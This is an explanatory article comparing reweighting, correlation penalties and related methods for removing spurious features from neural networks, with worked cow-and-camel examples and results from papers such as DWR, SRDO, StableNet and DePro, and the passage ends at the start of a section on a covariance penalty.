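# Removing spurious features from neural networks: how decorrelation, erasure and filtering compare, and what they assume about sparsity

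## What is a spurious feature, and why does a network come to rely on it?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change or vanish in other data. A core feature keeps its relation to the label in new data. Papers on stable learning, which looks for predictors that survive a change of data source, call it a stable variable. Neural networks often come to depend on spurious features, and tests on data from the same source as the training data don't reveal this dependence. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe some well-known cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays used markers specific to each hospital, which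 helped predict the label because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Researchers call this failure shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect, among other names. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to unrelated signals.

The usual illustration of a spurious feature is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by telling green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That expectation has to come from outside the dataset, because nothing in a single shuffled pool of photographs marks the grass as the wrong cue and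 the animal's outline as the right one. A method for removing spurious features therefore needs extra information, such as labels for the background or an assumption about what spurious features look like.

### One hundred animals

Take 100 photographs, divided as follows.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 45 | 5 |
| Camels | 5 | 45 |

The label is the species, the core feature is the animal's shape, and the spurious feature is the background. A group is the set of examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. There are four groups here, two with 45 examples each and two with 5 each.

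Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Each group counts towards this average in proportion to its size. A classifier that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 90 of the 100 images right, with 100% accuracy in the two large groups and 0% in the two small ones. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. On new data with equal numbers from each group, it would score 50%, no better than chance.

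Trained networks seldom fail that completely, but the gap between their average and worst-group accuracy is large. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land that usually matched the type of bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A common image network with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. The figures for MultiNLI were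 82.5% and 65.7%.

The same networks had classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in their worst group. So they had fitted the exceptions too, probably using details specific to individual examples, but this did not carry over to new members of the group. A network could get all 100 cows and camels right and still label the next cow on sand a camel. This failure would not show up in training accuracy or average test accuracy.

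A representation is the vector of numbers, called activations, that a network computes for an input at a given layer. The last layer of a classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. A network can therefore represent information about shape but give it little weight in its answer.

### Why the background comes first

Networks rely on spurious features not only because they are simple but also because they carry real information. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁ and the variance of the noise between X₁ and Y are both σ², while the noise between Y and X₂ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables then gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, that is 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the effect. The prediction fails if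 someone changes X₂ directly, but no linear predictor does better on the training data.

This does not explain the cow example. Shape predicts the label correctly in all 100 photographs and background in only 90, so a network that used shape alone would reach a lower loss. The network relies on the background because it is easier to learn and, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out, using it barely increases the loss. Trained networks tend to depend on simple features, which researchers call simplicity bias.

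Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an extreme preference for simple features. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label perfectly, but the trained networks relied only on the digit, and replacing the photograph left their predictions unchanged. In other synthetic datasets, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than every complex one. These tasks are artificial, and later work appears to qualify the first result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features, and reports networks that do use the photograph in the same task.

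It is hard to define what makes a feature simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. When two features predicted equally well, models relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was four times as available, they relied more on it even though it predicted less well, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks than in shallow ones. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds a similar difference in availability into a numerical cow-and-camel problem by multiplying the animal coordinates by 0.01 and leaving the background coordinates at full size.

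The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Up to a constant, the cost of a predictor p on N examples is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. For the animals, the background leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label and the shape leaves none. Over 100 images the difference comes to 47 bits. If a description of cow and camel shapes takes more than 47 bits beyond what grass and sand take, the background rule is the shorter solution. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the shape rule could cost up to about 4,700 bits more and still win.

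Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits and found that the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. In their second scenario, the spurious feature was more complex than the digit's shape. The images carried watermarks that predicted the label very well but came in many patterns. At intermediate dataset sizes, simplicity bias protected the networks by favouring the digit's shape, but with more data they came to rely on the watermarks.

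Which features a network relies on also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser. In the linear networks they analysed, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. They then added to each handwritten digit a single pixel whose position indicated which digit it was. When the pixel was faint, SGD was more accurate than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon was more accurate when the pixel was bright. So SGD's bias towards strong features helps when the core feature is stronger than the spurious one and hurts when it is weaker.

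### Setting the difficulty by hand

Most of these experiments fix the two features in advance and leave the reader to judge how much simpler one is than the other. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) makes the difference in complexity adjustable. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of coordinates determines the core feature, which equals the label, a second set determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The parameter λ is the share of examples in which the two features agree, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The cow and camel data have λ = 0.9.

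Each feature is either a parity or a staircase function. A parity is the product of its coordinates, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. A staircase is +1 if the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. Features with more coordinates, or a higher degree, are harder to learn, and for parities the difficulty grows exponentially. Staircases are much easier because learning each term helps with the next, and Qiu and colleagues consider them closer to real data. In the main parity experiment, the spurious feature had degree 4 and the core feature had degree 10.

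They trained a two-layer network on a constant supply of fresh examples and measured how closely its answers followed each feature on balanced data. They also measured how well a newly fitted last layer could predict each feature from the network's representation, which shows whether the network has learned a feature even if it doesn't use it.

The first finding is that spurious features slowed the learning of the core feature. Simpler ones delayed it most, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. A stronger correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which training time rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99 the network eventually learned the core feature, though it had unlimited data. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) discusses this work alongside gradient starvation, in which learning one predictive feature inhibits the learning of another.

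The animal example shows how the delay arises. Suppose that one part of the network already uses the background as well as possible, and so answers with 90% confidence. Each image then pushes on the rest of the network in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong species. That probability is 0.1 for each of the 90 ordinary images and 0.9 for each of the 10 exceptions, so the total push towards shape is 9 + 9 = 18. Without the background, every image would start at 0.5, for a total of 50, so the background reduces the push to 36% of its original size. Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ). It falls slowly at first and then steeply, from 0.96 at λ = 0.6 to 0.04 at λ = 0.99, which may explain part of the threshold.

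The neurons also split into two groups, one that kept its weight on the spurious coordinates and one that gradually shifted its weight to the core coordinates. In image datasets, where single neurons are harder to interpret, Qiu and colleagues fitted the last layer twice, once to the spurious feature and once to the core feature, and found that very few neurons had large weights both times. They use this separation to explain why last-layer retraining works. That method refits only the final layer, usually on balanced data.

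Learning the core feature did not remove the spurious one. At high λ it remained readable from the representation, and its weights in the last layer stayed large even after long training with regularisation, an added penalty on the weights. Write γ for the strength with which the network's score follows the core feature and s for the same strength on the spurious feature. The average loss is then

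λ · log(1 + e^−(γ+s)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^−(γ−s)).

At λ = 0.9 and γ = 0, the best value of s is log 9, about 2.2. The best s falls as γ grows, but by the formula it stays above half of log 9, about 1.1, for every finite γ. A little extra confidence still reduces the loss on the 90 ordinary images by more than it increases the loss on the 10 exceptions. At λ near 0.6, by contrast, the spurious feature faded during training.

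Finally, Qiu and colleagues question methods that rely on the network learning the spurious feature first. The best known, Just Train Twice, trains a first network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the minority examples, and gives them more weight in a second training run. This works if the first network has learned only the spurious feature, as it had in the experiments with parities. With staircases, the network learned both features at once. The overlap between the guessed and true minority examples (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) never reached 0.5, and worst-group accuracy did not improve.

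### What later work confirms and corrects

The theory in *Complexity Matters* assumed the state of the network at the start of each stage. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer network through the whole of training. The core feature, which determines the label, is whether two of the d coordinates differ. The spurious feature is a third coordinate that agrees with the label in most examples. Early on, both features grow at the same multiplicative rate, but the spurious one has a head start of roughly √d. Once the network classifies the majority examples with confidence, the core feature's growth falls off exponentially. By the time the same network would have learned the task without the spurious feature, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows.

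The proof covers only minorities whose share shrinks towards zero as d increases, so it doesn't cover a fixed 10%. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar report simulations with 100 coordinates. With a 10% minority, the core feature stayed small. With larger minorities, several neurons learned it after around 500 steps, the network divided into separate subnetworks, and the spurious feature remained. The length of training probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Qiu and colleagues, who saw eventual success at λ = 0.99. In an idealised calculation for a single neuron, the core feature overtakes the spurious one at any fixed minority share m, growing at the rate 2m(1 − m) · log((1 − m)/m). The rate is 0.40 at a share of 10% and 0.09 at 1%.

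The slowdown has been proven, at least for this pair of features, but the evidence for the subnetworks and the persistence of the spurious feature is experimental. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a second proof that networks learn the spurious part faster at first, which applies when training is nearly linear. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) repeats the staircase experiment with Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. With Adam, the network used the core features more and forgot or down-weighted the spurious ones, whereas with SGD it stayed heavily reliant on the spurious ones. "Spurious features are not forgotten" is therefore best read as a result about SGD under strong correlation.

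### Three senses of sparsity

Methods for removing spurious features often assume that something is sparse, and the word covers three different assumptions.

Having few core features means that the label depends on a small number of the available features. For example, whether a torch lights up depends on its battery, bulb and switch, no matter how many other features of the torch we record.

Rare activation means each feature is present in only a small share of inputs. For example, a dictionary holds tens of thousands of words, but an email contains perhaps a hundred of them, so most words are absent from most emails.

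A concentrated spurious signal occupies one or a few directions in the representation, or in the change that training makes to the weights. Similarly, a yellow lamp tints every pixel of a photograph, but a single colour slider can correct the tint because it shifts all the pixels the same way.

None of these implies another. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the label depends on only two of the d coordinates, so there are few core features. But every coordinate is +1 or −1 in every example, so none is rarely active. Their spurious signal is a single coordinate, whereas Qiu and colleagues can spread it over several without changing the number of core coordinates.

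A method can need one kind of sparsity and work worse under another. A procedure that weights the examples so that all features vary independently, then picks out the ones that matter, works better when there are few core features to find but worse when features are rarely active. Two independent features that are each present in 1% of inputs occur together in one input out of 10,000, so a training set of that size has about one example of the pair, and any conclusion about the pair depends on that example. A method that deletes a direction from the representation doesn't need the core features to be few. It needs the spurious signal to be concentrated in a few directions, because each further direction it deletes may remove some of the core signal.

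### Four places to intervene

The main methods differ in what they change. Two of them aim to decorrelate features, which means making them statistically independent, or at least linearly uncorrelated, in the data or representation that the predictor learns from. Erasure changes a representation so that a predictor, usually a linear one, can no longer recover a chosen feature from it. A representation-distance filter (not an established name) selects or reweights training examples by how far they lie from other examples or from a class centre. Delzer and Bender sort the image-classification methods they test in a similar way, by whether each alters the dataset, the representation or the training objective.

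| Family | What it changes | In the cow and camel data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Example weights | Each of the 10 exceptions counts nine times as much as an ordinary image |
| Correlation penalty | Training loss | The loss rises when features inside the network vary together |
| Erasure | Representation | The direction that separates grass from sand disappears |
| Representation-distance filter | Training set | Images stay or go according to their distance from other cows or other camels |

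## How does reweighting the training examples decorrelate features?

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in the training loss, so that in the weighted data the background carries no information about the animal.

Half of the 100 animals are cows and half of the backgrounds are grass, so if animal and background were independent, each of the four groups would hold 25 images. Each image's weight is therefore 25 divided by the number of images in its group. The 45 cows on grass each get a weight of 25/45, or about 0.556, and the five cows on sand each get 25/5, or 5. Similarly, each camel on sand gets 0.556 and each camel on grass gets 5. The weights add up to 100. On the weighted data, a classifier that uses only the background is right half the time.

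This has a price, because uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted sample is worth. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

100² / (90 × 0.556² + 10 × 5²) = 10,000 / 277.8 = 36.

The ten exceptions now carry half the total weight, so an average over the 100 weighted images is about as noisy as an average over 36 equally weighted ones.

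The general rule for two balanced binary features is short. Let ρ be their correlation. Each of the two common groups holds a share (1 + ρ)/4 of the examples and each of the two rare groups holds (1 − ρ)/4. Independence requires a quarter in each, so the weights are 1/(1 + ρ) and 1/(1 − ρ). The average squared weight is then

½ · 1/(1 + ρ) + ½ · 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/(1 − ρ²).

Since the average weight is 1, the effective sample size after reweighting is 1 − ρ² times the original. In the animal example, ρ = 0.8, which leaves 36%. A correlation of 0.5 would leave 75%, and 0.99 would leave 2%. This fraction equals Qiu and colleagues' factor 4λ(1 − λ), with ρ = 2λ − 1, so the correlations that most slow the learning of the core feature also reduce the effective sample size the most.

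At ρ = 1 the rare groups are empty and 1/(1 − ρ) is undefined. Suppose cows on grass have a fraction a of the total weight and camels on sand have the rest. With both features coded as 0 or 1, their weighted covariance is a(1 − a), which is zero only if one species has all the weight. Reweighting can't decorrelate the features here while keeping both species, because it can only give more weight to exceptions already in the data.

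That degenerate solution also exists for the original 100 images. Giving all the weight to the 45 cows on grass makes the covariance zero and leaves an effective sample size of 45, which is more than 36, but a classifier can't learn anything from cows alone. The rule 1 − ρ² applies to weights that keep both features balanced.

### Cancelling covariances: DWR

The method began with tabular data, where each feature has its own column. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) assumes that some columns are core and others spurious, that the analyst doesn't know which, and that the prediction model leaves out part of the true relationship.

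House prices show why the last assumption matters. Suppose price depends on floor area and its square, but the analyst fits a linear model without the squared term. If very large houses in the training data tend to have swimming pools, the regression will attribute some of the missing term's effect to the pool. Its predictions will then be wrong in a region where whether a house has a pool depends on the climate instead of the house's size. With a correct model and enough data, ordinary regression would already give the pool a coefficient of zero.

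Kuang and colleagues' method, Decorrelated Weighted Regression (DWR), looks for example weights wᵢ that minimise the squared weighted covariance of every pair of columns, Σ Cov_w(xⱼ, xₖ)², where

Cov_w(xⱼ, xₖ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ − (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ.

For a fixed number of columns, some set of weights provably brings this sum to zero as the number of examples n grows. One solution weights each example by the product of the columns' separate densities divided by their joint density, the continuous version of 25/45 and 25/5. Many other solutions exist, so DWR also limits the average squared weight. If the weights average 1, a limit of λ₃ keeps the effective sample size at n/λ₃ or more. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and improving the coefficients of a weighted regression, with a cap on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

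Covariance measures only linear dependence, so two columns can have zero covariance even if one determines the other. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding powers of the columns where this matters, but their main method cancels only the covariances between the original columns.

### Turning a classifier into weights: SRDO

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) aims to make the features fully independent, because correlated features can magnify the errors of a slightly wrong linear model. If the model's error is at most δ at any point, the error in the estimated coefficients can reach δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the variance of the data in the direction where they vary least). For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99, γ² is 0.01, so the error in the coefficients can be ten times δ, and more data doesn't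 help.

The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO) builds a second table by filling each column with random draws from the same column of the original. Each column keeps its own distribution, but the links between columns disappear. SRDO then trains a classifier to distinguish resampled rows from real ones. It weights each real row by the classifier's probability that the row is resampled divided by its probability that the row is real, then rescales the weights to average 1.

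In the animal example, the resampled table has about 25 images in each group. Cows on sand have 25 resampled rows and 5 real ones, so a well-calibrated classifier gives each of these rows a 25/30 probability of being resampled, and the ratio is 25/5, or 5. For cows on grass, the ratio is 25/45, or 0.556. The classifier recovers the example's weights without a list of groups. It can do the same for continuous features if its probabilities are accurate.

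Shen and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the density of the data stays within fixed bounds relative to a uniform density. Normally distributed features violate this condition. For two of them, the average squared value of the exact weights is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, because combinations that are very rare in the data, such as one high value with one low value, need very large weights. A trained classifier gives finite weights that only approximate the exact ones.

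Reweighting reduces the bias term of the estimation error but usually increases the noise term, which is proportional to √(E[w²]/n), or one over the square root of the effective sample size. A simulation with five pairs of columns, each pair correlated at 0.9, shows the trade-off. With 500 examples, SRDO's total coefficient error was 3.42, against 3.24 for ordinary regression. With 10,000 examples it was 2.76 against 3.17, and the average prediction error across test environments fell from 1.57 to 1.27.

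Shen and colleagues also trained models on the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on houses from six building periods up to 2015. SRDO was about as accurate as the other methods on the first two periods and more accurate on the last four, where the data presumably differed more from the training set.

### What unlimited data would guarantee

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains both methods as ways of selecting features. It defines the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S of features for which E[Y | S] = E[Y | X], so once S is known, the remaining features don't change the expected label. In the house example, the set includes the floor area but not the pool.

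Their theorem shows that a feature outside this set has a coefficient of exactly zero in a weighted linear regression, whichever weights the analyst uses to make the features independent. If a feature is inside the set, some weights make its coefficient non-zero.

Spurious features get zero coefficients because the weights make the features independent and centre each one at zero. Each regression coefficient can then be calculated separately, and the coefficient of a spurious feature v is E_w[vY] / E_w[v²]. The expected label is some function f of the core features S alone, so the numerator equals E_w[v] · E_w[f(S)], which is zero because v has a mean of zero. The function f does not have to be linear, so a linear regression can give spurious features zero coefficients even when the true relationship is curved.

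The guarantee for core features is weaker, since it is only that suitable weights exist. If Y = s² and the weighted values of s are symmetric around zero, the coefficient of s is zero even though s completely determines Y. Xu and colleagues consider such failures very rare.

The theorem requires an unlimited number of examples and exact weights. Every combination of feature values must occur in the training data, which rules out perfect correlation. The test data may differ from the training data in how often each combination occurs, but not in which combinations are possible or how the label depends on the features. The definition covers regression with squared loss and classification with two classes, but may not cover classification with more than two.

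For finite data, Xu and colleagues bound the error by terms that shrink as the sample grows, plus a term for the inaccuracy of the weights. A larger sample doesn't remove that last term if the method estimates the wrong weights, and DWR is more prone to this than SRDO because DWR removes only linear dependence. In simulations with 10,000 examples, five core features and five others, both methods identified the core features better than standard selection methods did. But when a small neural network generated part of the outcome and the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed to find the core features, while SRDO did much better.

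### From columns to activations: StableNet

Images don't come with a separate variable for each feature, such as grass. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats each activation in the network's representation as a feature and chooses the example weights accordingly. The activations aren't labelled as core or spurious, so the paper's method, StableNet, tries to make every pair independent.

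Activations can depend on each other in complicated ways, which covariance would miss. Suppose that A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B = A². Their covariance is zero although A determines B. But cos(A) and cos(B) are both 1 when A is 0, and both 0.54 otherwise, so these transformed values are perfectly correlated. StableNet uses this idea with random Fourier features, which are functions of the form

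h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ),

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is a random angle. It applies several such functions to each activation, and Zhang and colleagues consider five enough. For every pair of activations, it then computes the covariances between the two sets of transformed values, squares them and adds them up. The weights minimise the total over all pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' published formula for this step multiplies the values on both sides by the example's weight, so the weight is squared, whereas DWR applies it once. For the animals, with both features coded as +1 and −1 and no Fourier functions, the squared version would allow weights in a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, leaving a correlation of 0.5. Anyone who implements the method should check which version the code uses.

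StableNet alternates between updating the network on the weighted loss and updating the example weights to decorrelate the new activations, starting from equal weights. Dependence across the whole dataset is hard to judge from a training batch of a few dozen images, so StableNet stores blended activations and weights from earlier batches and adds them to the current batch when it learns the new weights. The stored blocks change at different speeds, so some reflect recent batches and others a longer history. Prediction doesn't use the example weights, so it takes as much computation as in an ordinary network.

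Zhang and colleagues report better results than competing methods on four image benchmarks, including settings where one source dominates the training data and settings where the link between object and background reverses in the test data. The theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't directly apply here, because it assumes fixed columns that separate core from spurious features. A single activation can mix the two, and the activations change while the example weights adapt to them.

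### The same idea on text: DePro

*Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies almost the same weighting to BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Its method, DePro, decorrelates the coordinates of the vector that represents the whole input. A second component, purification, strengthens the link between this vector and the words that most affect the loss.

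They trained on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, and on FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a document. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words, and HANS tests for reliance on this spurious feature. FEVER-Symmetric, which has two versions, tests for spurious features in models trained on FEVER. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the DePro figures are averages over five runs.

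| | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Purification only | 84.7 | 63.2 | 85.9 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Decorrelation only | 82.6 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Full DePro | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Decorrelation alone produces most of the full method's gains. It adds 7.6 of the 9.2 points on HANS and 9.1 of the 10 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. It also lowers scores by 1.7 points on MultiNLI and 1.8 on FEVER. Some loss is expected because the spurious features do predict the label in data from the same source as the training set, and because the weights reduce the effective sample size.

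Dou and colleagues also replaced the random Fourier features with a beta-VAE, a network that compresses its input into a code and pushes the code's coordinates towards independence. Accuracy on HANS was 70.3% with Fourier features and 67.3% with the beta-VAE, and on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric it was 69.2% and 65.9%. They attribute the gap to the information that compression discards. Both variants included purification, so the results compare the two ways of decorrelating only within DePro, not as independent methods.

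DePro beats earlier methods by much less than it beats plain BERT. The best competitor, MoCaD, reached 70.0% on HANS and beat DePro by half a point on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. The best number of Fourier functions differed between the test sets, so tuning may account for differences this small.

### The cost of decorrelating everything

Decorrelating every pair of features is a cautious choice when nobody knows which features are spurious, but it can remove most of the effective sample size. Suppose ten balanced binary features form five separate pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8. Decorrelating one pair leaves 36% of the effective sample size, so decorrelating all five leaves 0.36⁵, or 0.6%. A dataset of 10,000 examples then has an effective sample size of about 60. If four of those pairs join core features to each other, as when an animal's ears and tail vary together, decorrelating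 them has no benefit. Decorrelating only the fifth pair would leave an effective sample size of 3,600.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, make this objection to DWR and SRDO. Their remedy is to run the same weight-learning procedure ten times from different random starting points and average the ten sets of weights. Averaging more than ten sets added negligible gain.

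A strict version of DWR sets every weighted mean and covariance to zero. These conditions are linear in the weights, so if two sets of weights satisfy them, any average of the two does too. With p features there are p(p + 1)/2 + 1 conditions, or 56 for ten features. A dataset with more examples than conditions has infinitely many solutions if it has one. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for SRDO under restrictions on the form of the weighting function.

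Averaging helps because the expected error of the weights is the sum of a squared bias, a variance term inversely proportional to the number of runs, and a term for how strongly the errors of different runs agree. Averaging can reduce all of these except the bias. It also evens out extreme weights, which raises the effective sample size. But making the features independent lowers the effective sample size, and averaging can't fully undo that. In the animal example, any balanced solution gives each group a total weight of 25, and no average of such solutions has an effective sample size above 36 images.

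In one of the simulations, the core features had correlations of 0.9 with each other. The table gives the average prediction error over the test environments.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR with averaging | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
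| SRDO with averaging | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |

Averaging improved both methods at every size, but DWR with averaging beat ordinary regression only at 15,000 examples. SRDO with averaging was barely ahead of ordinary regression at 1,000 examples and behind it at the larger sizes, though its error varied less between environments. Averaging did better on nonlinear data. With 25,000 examples, it cut SRDO's error from 0.231 to 0.151, compared with 0.249 for an ordinary neural network. Averaging therefore helps and takes little extra compute, but it doesn't make reweighting safe for small datasets with strongly correlated core features. Sparse Variable Independence addresses this problem more directly by combining reweighting with a sparsity constraint, but it is slower and also uses the labels.

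### Features that predict nothing

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can also learn features that have no correlation with the label, and then fail when those features change. Unlimited data would not remove this objection to decorrelation, which assumes that a network relies on the background because the background predicts the label.

The mathematical model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a sum of core features, whose sign follows the class, and background features, whose strength is independent of the class. Every feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the core features predict the class perfectly. The background features don't predict the class at all, so they are not spurious in the sense used so far. The brightness of the photographs would be a background feature if bright and dull pictures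 were equally common among cows and camels. In training, the strength of each background feature lies between 0 and 1. In the test data it lies between −1 and 0, while the core features behave as before.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input and passes it through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. Zhang and colleagues follow this network's training with stochastic gradient descent and prove what happens in three steps.

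First, a large share of the neurons become one-sided, meaning they respond mostly to one class. For example, a neuron that happens to respond slightly more to cows at the start strengthens that response until it is active for almost all cows and hardly any camels.

A neuron that is active mainly for one class also learns background features. The push on its weight for a background feature is proportional to one term minus another. The first term is the feature's average strength among the examples of the neuron's own class that activate it, multiplied by that class's share of the data. The second is the same quantity for the other class. Suppose the classes are the same size and brightness averages 0.5 in both. A neuron that is active for every cow and no camel then receives a push of ½ × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25 towards brightness. If it were equally active for both classes, the two terms would cancel.

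Finally, the change in the background disrupts the core signal. Suppose a neuron receives 1.0 from the animal's shape and 0.6 from brightness in training. If the brightness contribution changes sign, the sum drops from 1.6 to 0.4. If brightness contributed more than 1.0, the sum would fall below zero, the ReLU would output zero, and the information about shape would be lost. In the theorem, the training loss tends to zero while the test loss does not.

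The same network without ReLUs does not show this effect. All its neurons respond to both classes, so the pushes from the two classes cancel and the weights on the background features stay close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in numerical experiments with other nonlinear activation functions and with adaptive optimisers.

Reweighting does not directly help in this model, because the background features are already independent of the label and the core features. It also does not stop neurons from responding more strongly to one class.

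Zhang and colleagues gathered evidence from real networks using a teacher and a student. The teacher was a pre-trained image encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and copes well with changes in the data. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested both classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data, using six pre-trained models and eight datasets.

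The students were about as accurate as their teachers on familiar data, but they were less robust. Robustness here means accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what accuracy on familiar data would predict. On five unfamiliar test sets based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did even worse on two other datasets, iWildCam and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the difference between students and teachers, since any in the teacher's representation should harm both alike.

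This is good evidence that giving the representation a suitable target isn't enough, but weaker evidence that contamination is the cause. The student matched its teacher only on training images, and many functions that match the teacher on those images differ from it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues do find one-sided neurons in the trained students. They also added red pixels to images at random, regardless of label, and visualisations of the trained network's features then showed clear differences in colour. Neither finding measures how much of the robustness gap contamination explains.

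Reweighting can be defended because the two theories describe different changes in the data. Xu and colleagues assume that the test data contain only combinations of values that also occur in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues move the background features into a range that the network has never seen. The first theory covers cows on sand if the training set has a few of them, while the second covers cows on snow if the network has never seen snow. DWR and weighted regression after SRDO also use linear models, and the proof about networks without ReLUs suggests that these are much less vulnerable. The objection therefore applies most strongly to StableNet and DePro, whose features come from nonlinear networks.

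Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in their model, restricting weight updates to the directions of the core features might help, but finding those directions without already knowing the features is an open problem. They also conjecture, from preliminary evidence, that pre-training on diverse data keeps the uncorrelated features in the representation but arranges them linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features.

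## Does penalising correlation inside the network have the same effect?

Penalising correlation inside a network doesn't have the same effect as reweighting, although papers call both decorrelation. Reweighting breaks the link between grass and cows in the weighted data. A penalty on correlation between hidden units changes only the network's representation of the images, which is made up of those units' activations. The photographs and their weights stay the same, so grass still appears behind 90% of the cows.

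An example with two hidden units shows the difference. Let a be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If one unit holds a and the other holds b, their correlation is 0.8. If the units instead hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, their covariance is exactly zero. The first is then non-zero only for the 90 ordinary images, and the second only for the 10 exceptions. But each unit depends on the background as much as on the animal, and the next layer can add or subtract them to recover either feature.

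### A covariance penalty: DeCov

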